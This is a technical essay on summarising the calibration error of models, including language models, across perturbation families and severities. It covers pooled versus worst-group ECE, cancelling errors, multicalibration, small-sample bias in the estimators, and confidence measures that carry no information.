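Some papers average over cells instead of families. On the CIFAR benchmarks, *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* averages ECE over 85 cells (17 corruption types at five severities) and calls the result cECE. If a method's ECE rose by 34 points at every severity on one type alone, its cECE would rise by only two points.

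### Why pooled ECE is never above the worst

If the groups don't overlap and the tester uses the same bins for all of them, the summaries have a fixed order. The excess confidence of all the answers in a bin is the sum of the groups' excess confidences, and the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. With $n_g$ answers in group $g$ and $n$ in total,

$$\text{ECE}(\text{all}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_m \Bigl|\sum_g D_m(Q_g)\Bigr| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_m \sum_g \bigl|D_m(Q_g)\bigr| = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{ECE}(Q_g) \;\le\; \max_g \text{ECE}(Q_g)$$

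Pooled ECE is therefore at most the size-weighted average of the group ECEs, which is at most the worst group's ECE. Pooled ECE equals the average when no bin has one group overconfident and another underconfident. The average equals the worst group's ECE when all groups have the same ECE. By the same argument within each family, worst-cell ECE is at least as large as worst-family ECE.

Both conditions of the proof matter in practice. Some testers use bins with equal numbers of answers and recompute the bin edges for each group, and the order can then fail. It can also fail if the average isn't weighted by group size. Suppose one group has 900 answers and an ECE of 10 points, and another has 100 answers and an ECE of zero. Pooled ECE is 9 points, but the unweighted average is 5.

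### Errors that cancel

Suppose a model gives every answer 80% confidence. It gets 90% of reworded questions right and 70% of misspelled ones, and the test has equal numbers of each. Overall accuracy is 80%, so pooled ECE is zero, although the model is 10 points underconfident on reworded questions and 10 points overconfident on misspelled ones. Recalibration that only maps each confidence to a new one cannot fix this, because every answer has the same confidence. If three quarters of real users' questions are misspelled, accuracy falls to 75% and pooled ECE rises to 5 points, even though the model has not changed.

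Cancellation also makes it impossible to calculate pooled ECE from the group figures alone. Across all four families, defense A's pooled ECE is 8 points if every error is overconfidence, but 2 points if the model is overconfident on distractors and underconfident on the other three families. Defense B's could be as high as 10.5 points, or as low as zero if typos and distractors err in one direction and rewording and formatting in the other, since 9 + 12 = 10 + 11. Either defense could therefore have the lower pooled ECE with the same family figures.

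Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, built a predictor of whether answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, are correct, and calibrated it by topic. Among answers about computer security to which the predictor gave 70% to 80% confidence, mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which looks nearly perfectly calibrated. They then split these answers by whether the model's written reasoning had seriously considered more than one answer.

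| Answers | Number | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several plausible answers considered | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% | 25.6 points over |
| The rest | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% | 14.2 points under |
| Both together | 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% | 1.4 points over |

The size-weighted average of the two gaps is 18.7 points, about 13 times the gap when the groups are combined. The groups are small, and Fedorova and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it is weak evidence of how often cancellation is this severe. But chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

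Errors of opposite sign often come from mixing easy and hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that language models are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. If a test pools lightly and heavily altered questions, underconfidence on the light alterations may offset overconfidence on the heavy ones.

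Calibration errors on different corruptions of the same severity may also offset each other. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studied *grouping loss*, which is how much the true chance of being right varies among answers with the same confidence. In the example with 90% and 70% accuracy, both groups are 10 points from the average, so the grouping loss is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The paper estimated it for image classifiers by dividing images with similar confidence into groups based on the network's internal features, then comparing accuracy across the groups.

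Perez-Lebel and colleagues ran this on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, once with only snow and once with one of 19 corruptions chosen at random for each image. The networks had more grouping loss on snow alone than on the mixture. They suggest that the unevenness from one corruption cancels the opposite unevenness from another. They offer this as an intuition and compared the mixture with only one single corruption, but we would expect such cancellation from the arithmetic of pooling. On another set of altered images, recalibrating the confidences brought the overall calibration loss close to zero but barely changed the grouping loss.

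### The curve over severity

Averaging calibration error over severities can hide a defense's failure on strong perturbations when it works well on mild ones. Suppose a team tests each held-out perturbation family at three severities and every calibration error is overconfidence, so that each family's expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of its ECEs at the three severities.

| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Family |
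|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rewording | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| A, formatting | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| A, distractors | 5 | 17 | 38 | 20 |
| **A, average** | 3 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| B, rewording | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| B, formatting | 10 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| B, distractors | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| **B, average** | 10 | 11 | 12 | 11 |

A is far better at severity 1 and slightly better at severity 2, but worse at severity 3. Its worst cell has a calibration error of 38 points, against 13 for B. A's error is also rising steeply at the last severity tested, so stronger perturbations would probably increase it further.

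Ovadia and colleagues (2019) compared how well methods for estimating uncertainty hold up when the inputs change. They applied 16 types of shift, each at five intensities, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. For each method and intensity, they drew a box plot with the quartiles of ECE across the 16 types and whiskers at the best and worst type, so readers can see the typical error, the spread and the worst case together.

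Temperature scaling had low ECE at low intensities, but two other methods generally held up better at high ones. An *ensemble* averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks, and *dropout* averages many predictions from one network while randomly switching off parts of it. Ovadia and colleagues also published the quartiles of ECE over all the altered versions:

| Data and method | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
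|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no correction | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, no correction | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| ImageNet, dropout | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

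Dropout and the ensemble are real counterparts to the two defenses in the invented example. On CIFAR-10, dropout has lower ECE than the ensemble at the 25th percentile and the median, but its ECE is 6.4 points higher at the 75th percentile. Even temperature scaling beats the ensemble at the 25th percentile. Someone who tested only mild shifts would have little reason to use an ensemble of ten networks.

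Temperature scaling lowered ECE at every quartile for both image sets, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered ECE by more points at the 75th percentile than at the 25th. But it raised ECE at all three quartiles in a test on predicting clicks on advertisements, where Ovadia and colleagues replaced a growing share of the category labels in the data with random ones. The median ECE in that test was 11.3% with temperature scaling and 9.7% without correction.

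*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports results by severity and by corruption type for CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories. Every method in the table below was fitted on clean images only. Isotonic regression learns a rising, step-shaped map from confidence to accuracy. AdaTS averages the network's logits over several altered copies of each image. The paper's own method, QaTS, ranks each image's confidence among those of the calibration images and gives low-ranked images a higher temperature. The figures are for one network, a ViT-B/16, averaged over the 15 corruption types:

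| Method | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.8% | 15.7% | 22.6% | 33.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 9.4% | 13.9% | 19.9% | 29.3% |
| AdaTS | 5.3% | 13.6% | 20.0% | 29.5% |
| Isotonic regression | 4.7% | 13.8% | 15.6% | 20.6% |
| QaTS | 2.3% | 3.4% | 5.4% | 9.9% |

On clean images, AdaTS's ECE is slightly more than half that of temperature scaling. At severity 1 this advantage is almost gone, and from severity 2 on AdaTS is very slightly worse. Isotonic regression is level with both at severity 1, but its ECE is almost nine points lower at severity 5. QaTS has the lowest ECE throughout, but it more than quadruples between clean images and the highest severity.

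These figures average over corruption types, and the paper shows the separate types only in a chart for severity 5. For each method, a reader sees 15 of the 75 cells and five averages, which is enough to find the worst type at the highest severity but not at the others. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) gives separate results for all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severities 3 and 5. It studies prediction sets, which list every label that passes a threshold, and it fits the threshold on clean images. The share of images for which no label passed ranged from 6.3% for brightness at severity 3 to 75.7% for contrast at severity 5, a range that an average over the 30 cells would hide.

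The curve should start with clean inputs, at severity zero. Delaunay audits small models that choose between fixed options, and reports how much ECE changes from clean to altered text for each perturbation family. Those changes were smaller than the models' error on the clean text of HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shortcuts such as word overlap, so a table of changes alone would leave out the largest calibration problem in that audit.

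The same severity level can be much harder in one perturbation family than in another, so a tester can also plot ECE against the undefended model's accuracy loss instead of the nominal severity level.

### Calibration within many overlapping groups

Questions can be grouped by subject or length as well as by perturbation family, so a long, misspelled question about medicine can belong to three groups. Researchers in algorithmic fairness introduced *multicalibration* in 2018 to cover such cases. It requires a predictor to be calibrated at every confidence level within every group on a given list, even when the groups overlap.

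Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied it to language models. They measure the error in group $g$ by the group average squared calibration error (gASCE):

$$\text{gASCE}(g) = \sum_p P(c = p \mid g)\,\bigl(P(\text{right} \mid c = p,\, g) - p\bigr)^2$$

Here $p$ runs over the confidence levels. The formula resembles ECE within one group, except that it squares the gaps, so its square root is a typical gap in which large gaps count for more. A gASCE of 0.01 corresponds to about 10 points. A predictor is $\alpha$-approximately multicalibrated if, for every group on the list,

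$$\text{gASCE}(g) < \frac{\alpha}{P(g)}$$

where $P(g)$ is the group's share of the data. The limit is looser for rare groups. With $\alpha = 0.001$, a group with 10% of the questions can have a typical gap of up to 10 points, and a group with 1% can have one of up to 32. A predictor can therefore satisfy the definition and still be badly calibrated on a rare perturbation.

The ordering proved above can also fail when groups overlap. If two overlapping groups cover all the questions, a model can be calibrated on each group but miscalibrated overall. This happens when it is overconfident on the questions the groups share and underconfident on the rest of each group. To test overall calibration, a tester has to include the full set of questions as a separate group.

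Detommaso and colleagues start from an existing confidence score and correct it step by step:

1. Round every score to a grid of levels.
2. For each combination of a group and a level, compute the average difference between correctness and confidence.
3. Find the combination with the largest squared difference, weighted by its share of the data.
4. Shift all the scores in that combination by the difference, then round again.
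5. Repeat until every group is within the limit.

In the example where every answer has 80% confidence, two such corrections raise confidence to 90% on the reworded questions and lower it to 70% on the misspelled ones. The Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.15. Pooled ECE is zero both before the first correction and after the second, so it does not show this improvement.

The correction requires identifying which groups a new question belongs to. This is fairly easy for topics. For perturbations, the system would have to detect typos or distractors, and a fluent but irrelevant sentence is harder to detect than a misspelling.

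Detommaso and colleagues tested several versions on four language models. They formed groups by having a model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, then measured gASCE on 16 topics from the exam benchmark MMLU. These are the mean and the worst of the topic figures they publish, each of which is already an average over the models:

| Method | Mean over topics | Worst topic |
|---|---|---|
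| No correction | 0.091 | 0.178 (ethics) |
| Ordinary histogram binning, no groups | 0.032 | 0.070 (ethics) |
| Multicalibration, improved version | 0.023 | 0.064 (religion) |

Histogram binning replaces the confidence in each bin with the accuracy measured there. Multicalibration reduced the mean calibration error by more than a quarter compared with histogram binning, but it reduced the error on the worst topic by less than a tenth. That topic still had a typical gap of about 25 points between confidence and accuracy. One possible reason is that the groups used for fitting were not the topics used for testing.

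When Fedorova and colleagues fitted and tested on the same topic groups, the difference was much larger. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, histogram binning without groups gave a mean gASCE of 0.041 and a worst-topic gASCE of 0.436, or typical gaps of 20 and 66 points. Multicalibration on topics lowered these to 0.009 and 0.090. On a safety task, they also added groups based on five further questions about the model's reasoning. The Brier score improved from 0.106 to 0.102 and mean gASCE stayed at 0.010, but the worst-topic gASCE rose from 0.062 to 0.106. Only the worst-topic figure suggests a possible problem, though some of its rise could be sampling noise.

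Multicalibration covers only the specified groups, and only on data similar to the fitting data. Detommaso and colleagues warn that the guarantee doesn't extend to prompts written by an attacker. Fedorova and colleagues fitted a topic-multicalibrated predictor on PopQA, where Qwen3-8B gets 21% of answers right, and tested it on MMLU, where the model gets 83% right. Mean gASCE was 0.316, compared with 0.106 for the uncorrected scores, presumably because the predictor had learned to expect wrong answers. Groups based on the model's reasoning transferred better than topics, with a mean gASCE of 0.131, but this was still worse than no correction.

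Neither study used perturbation families as groups. A developer could add them, but the defense would still need testing on a family left out of the fitting.

Measuring calibration by both group and confidence level also catches errors that a group's ECE can miss. In Yu and colleagues' French benchmark, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on altered questions fell sharply in one middle confidence bin, while its overall ECE barely changed. Between 80% and 100% confidence, accuracy was similar for original and altered questions. The drop in the middle bin would not affect a system that acts only on answers above 90% confidence, but a system that sends answers below 50% confidence to a human reviewer might send too many or too few.

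### When the average is the right choice

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world. Their benchmark gives all 15 types equal weight because nobody knows those frequencies for photographs in general. A company with logs of its users' questions can much better estimate how often each type of perturbation occurs in them.

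Suppose the logs show that 70% of altered questions have typos, 15% are reworded, 10% have odd formatting and 5% contain distractors. The weighted average is

$$0.70(2) + 0.15(4) + 0.10(6) + 0.05(20) = 3.6$$

points for defense A and 9.5 for defense B. A is clearly better for this company, even though it is much worse on distractors. Someone who chose by the worst family would accept nearly three times the average error to guard against one question in 20.

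For users who encounter only the held-out families, the choice between A and B depends on how common distractors are. If a share $d$ of questions contain distractors and the rest are split equally between rewording and formatting, A's average error is $5 + 15d$ and B's is $10.5 + 1.5d$, so A is better if $d$ is below about 0.41. A developer only needs enough evidence to tell which side of that threshold $d$ falls on.

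Worst-group error also depends heavily on which families the tester included. Dropping distractors would lower A's worst held-out error from 20 points to 6, and adding one contrived family could make any defense look bad. Adding or removing a family changes the average less. The largest of several noisy estimates also tends to be too high, so worst-group error takes more data to measure well.

### When the worst group is the right choice

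The case for the worst group starts from the inequality proved above. If a share $w_g$ of the questions in use come from family $g$, then

$$\text{ECE}(\text{mixture}) \;\le\; \sum_g w_g\,\text{ECE}(Q_g) \;\le\; \max_g \text{ECE}(Q_g)$$

whatever the shares are. Defense B's ECE is at most 12 points on any mixture of the four tested families, while the same guarantee for A is only 20 points. This is valuable when the frequencies are unknown or likely to change, for example when a company launches a new product or another program starts sending the model its questions. The limit does not cover untested families, and it assumes that each family looks the same in use as it did in the test. If real distractors are longer than the tested ones, the error may exceed it.

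Average ECE also doesn't show how unevenly the errors are spread across users. Some customers paste whole email threads into every question, so nearly all their questions contain distractors. Defense A gives them an ECE of about 20 points, and its low ECE on typos doesn't help them.

The harm from a calibration error may also grow faster than the error itself. If a company lets the model act alone on any answer with at least 90% confidence, and the model is overconfident by 20 points at that level, about 30% of those answers are wrong. The company's procedures may cope with 20% wrong answers but not with 30%. Such a failure matters more for a system that approves medical claims than for one that sorts newsletters.

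ECE ignores the direction of the error, so a high worst-group ECE is not always dangerous. If the model is 20 points underconfident on one perturbation family, too many correct answers go to human reviewers, which takes up their time but is usually safe. The tester should therefore report mean confidence minus accuracy beside the worst group's ECE.

### Compromises

The average gives the worst group no extra weight, and the maximum depends only on that group. Other useful summaries fall between the two. The mean ECE of the $k$ worst groups equals the maximum when $k$ is 1 and the average when $k$ is the number of groups. The root mean square squares the group ECEs before averaging them, so larger errors get more weight.

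| Summary of the three held-out families | Defense A | Defense B | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10.0 | 11.0 | A |
| Root mean square | 12.3 | 11.0 | B |
| Mean of the worst two | 13.0 | 11.5 | B |
| Worst | 20.0 | 12.0 | B |

A's lead on the average is small, so any extra weight on the worst family reverses it. If A's ECE on distractors were 14 points instead of 20, A would do better on the average, the root mean square and the mean of the worst two, and worse only on the maximum.

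Upper quartiles, which Ovadia and colleagues published, are another option when there are many cells. They are less sensitive than the maximum to a single odd cell, but they don't reflect how bad the cells above them are. If the error in the worst of 80 cells rose from 30 points to 60, the 75th percentile would stay the same, while the mean of the worst eight cells would rise by 3.75 points.

A developer can also set a limit on the worst family's error and choose the defense with the lowest average among those within it. Only B meets a limit of 15 points, but A also meets a limit of 25 and has the lower average. The developer then has to state how much error is tolerable, which is easier to defend than a choice of $k$. The developer has to choose the summary before the test, when freezing the prompt and bins, because someone who has seen the grid can usually find a summary that favors the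 preferred defense. All of these summaries average over the questions in each group, so they are milder than a per-example worst case, which scores each question by the most damaging perturbation tried on it.

Readers whose users differ will need different weights, so the most useful thing to publish is the full grid of ECEs. From it they can compute any weighted average, the worst group and the compromises above, but not the pooled ECE for a new mixture of perturbations, because ECE does not record the direction of each error. If the tester also publishes the number of answers, mean confidence and accuracy for every bin in every cell, readers can add up the excess confidences with any weights and get the pooled ECE exactly.

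## When is a high worst-group figure noise, and when is a low one empty?

Worst-group expected calibration error (ECE) can be high for a perfectly calibrated model if the groups are small, and low for a model whose confidence carries no information about whether its answers are correct. A tester has to rule out both possibilities before drawing strong conclusions from the figure.

### The ECE of a perfect model

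If we sort 200 answers from a perfectly calibrated model into ten bins of 20, with a true accuracy near 80% in each bin, then on average 16 answers per bin are right, but chance will often make it 14 or 18. Because ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, both deviations add to the error instead of cancelling. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give this as the reason the usual estimate is too high on any finite sample.

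The size of the effect follows from the spread of a proportion. With accuracy $p$ and 20 answers in a bin, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/20} \approx 0.089$. If the gap is roughly normal around zero, its average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ times that. For $n$ answers in $M$ equally filled bins,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{M}{n}} = 0.80 \times 0.40 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{10}{200}} \approx 0.071$$

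A perfectly calibrated model has a measured calibration error of about 7 points (the exact binomial calculation gives 7.0). With 2,000 answers the error is about 2.3 points, and it takes about 10,000 to bring it down to one point.

The formula assumes independent answers and equally filled bins. Equal filling gives the most noise. With equal-width bins, a confident model puts most of its answers into the top one or two, so the noise is smaller. With 200 answers, a perfectly calibrated model has a measured calibration error of 3.9 points if its accuracy is 95% and 8.9 points if it is 50%. A harsh perturbation that pushes accuracy toward 50% therefore raises the noise even if calibration is no worse, and the group with the highest error may only be the hardest one.

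The noise matters less when the model really is miscalibrated. The table assumes 80% accuracy and the same overconfidence in all ten bins.

| True ECE | Average measured ECE, 200 answers | Average measured ECE, 2,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| 15 | 15.3 | 15.0 |

With 200 answers per group, a defense that removes a true calibration error of 5 points lowers the measured error by only about one point. Small tests still reveal bad defenses, but they make good ones hard to tell apart.

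Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same pattern under more realistic conditions. They fitted curves to the confidence and accuracy of ten image classifiers, simulated data from those curves, and compared the measured calibration error with the true error. The upward bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. With fewer than 500 examples, a test could reliably detect only miscalibration above 10%, and detecting 2% required more than 10,000 examples.

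Using fewer bins lowers the noise, but it lets errors of opposite sign inside a bin cancel. For one recalibrated ImageNet classifier, Kumar and colleagues measured a root-mean-square calibration error of about 2% with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer ones. The number of bins also affects results on language models. When Khan and Misri went from 5 to 20 bins, Laya's average ECE over question groups rose from 13.3% to 15.6%, but the ranking of the recalibration methods didn't change. A tester should at least use the same binning rule for every group and defense.

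### The worst of twenty groups

Taking the maximum adds a further upward bias. In the example with 200 answers, the perfect model's ECE varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The largest of 20 independent normal draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the worst of 20 such groups scores about

$$7.1 + 1.87 \times 1.7 \approx 10.3$$

points, even though every group is perfectly calibrated.

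The 20 groups are rarely independent, because testers usually alter the same questions in 20 ways. If the model got all 20 versions of each question right or all 20 wrong, with the same confidence, every group would have the same ECE and the maximum would be 7.1. Real tests fall between this extreme and full independence.

Fairness researchers ran into this problem when comparing a model's performance across demographic groups. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 groups and computed six common summaries of the differences between groups, three of them based on the highest or lowest group. All six were too high on average, and the excess grew with the number of groups. In one set-up, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 80%. By the same kind of calculation as above, the worst group will typically have a measured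 accuracy of about 65%.

This makes worst-group figures from different tests hard to compare. If two teams test equally good defenses with the same total number of questions, but one uses 40 perturbation types and the other uses 15, the team with 40 will usually report a higher worst-group ECE and be penalized for testing more thoroughly.

### Correcting for the noise

The simplest remedy is to give every group the same number of questions, and enough of them that no group has the largest error just because it is small. Where sizes must differ, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, divide each group's calibration error by the standard deviation it would have under perfect calibration, then take the maximum. They found that the result was mostly noise without this step. The adjusted maximum identifies the group with the strongest evidence of miscalibration,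 which may not have the largest error. For example, at 80% confidence, an error of 6 points of overconfidence is 6.7 standard deviations from zero in a group of 2,000 answers, while an error of 12 points is only 4.2 in a group of 200. The adjusted maximum would pick the larger group, so a tester who cares about the users in the smaller one should report the unadjusted errors too.

**Bias-corrected estimators** subtract the expected noise. For the squared calibration error, Kumar and colleagues analyzed an estimator that comes from weather forecasting. If bin $s$ has $n_s$ answers, mean confidence $c_s$ and accuracy $a_s$,

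$$\hat{E}^2 = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{n}\left[(c_s - a_s)^2 - \frac{a_s(1-a_s)}{n_s - 1}\right]$$

In the example with bins of 20, chance alone makes the squared gap average 0.008. The subtracted term also averages 0.008, so a perfectly calibrated model scores zero on average. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed grows with the square root of the number of bins for this estimator, and linearly for the uncorrected one.

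No such formula exists for ordinary ECE, so they proposed a heuristic that redraws each bin's accuracy at random around the observed value, measures how much the ECE rises, and subtracts that rise. This brought estimates closer to the truth on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it doesn't remove all the bias. For the perfect model with 200 answers, the redraws raise the ECE from about 7 points to about 10, so the corrected figure is still about 4.

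Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of answers, and propose using as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. The choice of bins can change which recalibration method looks best. For each of ten image classifiers, they used a fitted estimate of the true error to identify the best of three recalibration methods. Ranking the methods by ordinary ECE gave the same best method for three classifiers, and ranking them by their version of ECE did so for seven.

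The latest work drops the bins. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate the error by cross-validation:

1. Split the answers into five parts, and use four of them to fit a recalibration map from confidence to the chance of being right.
2. For each answer in the remaining part, check whether the map puts the chance of being right above or below the model's confidence.
3. If above, record the outcome (1 or 0) minus the confidence. If below, record the confidence minus the outcome.
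4. Repeat for each part and average everything.

For a perfectly calibrated model, the map predicts the direction of the error no better than chance, so the estimate averages out to zero. For any other model, the estimate is on average no higher than the true error. Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on simulated outcomes with a known true error, based on the predictions of real classifiers. Most estimators that fit and score on the same data came out too high in 69% to 98% of draws, compared with 13% to 34% for the variants of V-ECE. The V-ECE variants tend to come out low instead, and Berta and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator exists even in a very simple case. Ordinary estimators were better at *ranking* models by ECE when there were only two possible answers.

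The maximum of the corrected estimates is still biased upward, because it tends to select a group whose estimate came out high by chance. The floor in the next method includes that bias.

The tester can simulate a perfectly calibrated model by keeping the defended model's confidences, groups and bins, and replacing each real outcome with a random one that is right with probability equal to the confidence. The tester then computes the worst-group ECE and repeats the simulation a thousand times. If the real worst-group ECE is 11 points and the simulated ones average 10, there is little evidence of miscalibration. To allow for correlation between altered versions of the same question, the tester can run the simulation twice, once with independent outcomes and once with a single random number shared by all versions of a question. The true noise floor probably lies between the two results.

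The same kind of simulation can show in advance how many questions a test needs. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) ran its audit on simulated models with a hidden error of 0.05. The audit detected this error in 13% of runs with 100 prompts, 44% with 500 and 98% with 2,000.

**Resampling by source question** measures how much a figure would vary with a different set of questions. The tester draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all altered versions of each question together, and recomputes the figure. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) does this for a robustness test of language models, and *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) does it for 400 questions that each appear in three versions. Resampling single rows would overstate the amount of data. If a test has 200 questions with five typo versions each, and the model always gets all five right or all five wrong, the 1,000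 rows contain only 200 independent outcomes. A perfectly calibrated model would then have an ECE of about 7 points, rather than the 3 expected from 1,000 independent rows.

Resampling doesn't remove the upward bias and can worsen it, because each resample adds noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally accurate groups, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 runs, the ordinary 95% intervals for that variance never contained zero. After they corrected for both sources of noise, 99.7% of the intervals did.

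Intervals are more useful for the *difference* between two defenses, because much of the bias cancels. Suppose the two invented defenses from the previous section are tested on 1,000 questions per family, all their calibration error is overconfidence, and accuracy is near 80%. Defense A's one-point lead on the held-out average is then about as large as its standard error, while defense B's eight-point lead on distractors is more than four times its standard error. Differences measured in real evaluations can be just as uncertain. In Delaunay's audit, the 95% interval for the largest rise in ECE under typos includes zero.

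Finding the worst group on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other removes the upward bias from picking the highest of many noisy scores. This barely helps with plain ECE, which is itself biased upward in small groups. In the example with 20 groups of 200, each half has 100 answers per group, and a perfectly calibrated model's ECE on 100 answers is about 10.1 points, nearly the same as the 10.3 that the split was meant to avoid. The second half needs a score without this bias, such as mean confidence minus accuracy, which averages zero for a perfectly calibrated model because it takes no absolute value. That score misses errors that cancel within the group, so the tester can also report V-ECE or the corrected squared error.

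The group picked on the first half may not have the largest true error, so the result tends to fall a little below the true worst case. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) similarly replaces an upward bias with a downward one by picking a model's most common answer from one set of samples and estimating its confidence from a separate set.

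### Low error from uninformative confidence

A predictor that gives every answer the same confidence can have a low ECE, as Xia and colleagues showed with one that always gives 0.5. They simulated 100,000 questions of random difficulty with ten answers each, where an answer to a question of difficulty $d$ was right with probability $1-d$, and scored four ways of assigning confidence. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

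| Confidence given to an answer | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if it is right, 0 if wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| The question's true success rate | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0 or 1 at random, at that rate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

By ECE alone, the estimator that always gives 50% is as good as the one that knows every answer.

When perturbations are mild, a defense can have a low worst-group ECE even if it gives every input the same confidence. Its worst-group ECE is the largest gap between that confidence and any group's accuracy. If accuracy ranges from 76% to 80% across groups, a defense that always gives 78% has a worst-group ECE of 2 points.

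Small samples favor the flat defense further, because all its answers fall into one bin. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated, and each is tested on 200 answers with ten bins. A flat model that always reports 80% confidence has a measured ECE of about 2.3 points on average, while a model whose confidences spread evenly from 60% to 100%, filling the bins equally, averages about 6.6. The worst of 20 such groups would measure about 6 points for the flat model and nearly 10 for the other. A team that picks the lowest measured worst-group ECE would therefore choose the flat model, even though its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

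Xia and colleagues propose three further measures, each between 0 and 1, with higher being better:

- *Robustness* is one minus the typical spread of the confidence when the instructions around a question change but the answer's meaning doesn't. They used ten wordings of the instructions and left the question itself alone.
- *Stability* is one minus the typical spread across sampled answers to the same prompt that mean the same thing.
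- *Sensitivity* is how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

Always reporting 50% confidence gives perfect stability and zero sensitivity. Robustness compares only cases where the answer, and so its correctness, stays the same, so it doesn't conflict with the need for confidence to fall when a perturbation lowers accuracy.

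They measured ten confidence methods on eleven language models with four sets of factual questions. These are the averages over the models on PopQA, the set about obscure facts:

| Method and what it uses | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score (attention patterns) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Hidden score (internal activations) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
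| P(IK) (trained probe on the question) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Calib1 (separate trained model) | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| SAPLMA (trained probe on the answer) | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Platt scaling (rescaled answer probability) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| P(True) (model judges its own answer) | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
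| Sequence likelihood (answer probability) | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Boosted probability (dominant tokens) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The two methods with the lowest ECE also have the lowest AUROCs. SAPLMA's ECE is almost three times theirs, but it has the best Brier score and is much better at identifying which answers to check. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the attention score had an ECE of 0.02 but an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing.

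Robustness and stability were high for every method, so they hardly separate good methods from empty ones. Sensitivity was low, never above 0.25 on these two question sets. Xia and colleagues suggest that many methods make too little use of the answer. P(IK) is the clearest example because it reads only the question, so it gives every answer to that question the same confidence. It still had the best average rank over all the measures, so averaging ranks doesn't prevent an empty method from scoring well.

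How much sensitivity matters depends on the use. P(IK) separates questions the model can answer from those it can't with an AUROC of 0.82, so it can work well in a system that gives one answer per question. It can't help a system choose between several candidate answers. In a perturbation test, sensitivity matters when a typo leads the model to a different, wrong answer, because a method that ignores the answer can react only to the typo. The study is a limited guide here because it covers only short factual questions in English and used a language model to judge which answers matched.

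Recalibration can't repair a poor ranking of answers. In their study of unseen subtypes, Su and colleagues found that AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on four of the five benchmarks. They point out that this loss depends on the order of the confidences, which rescaling doesn't change. Recalibration can therefore cut the worst-group ECE without helping users spot the wrong answers.

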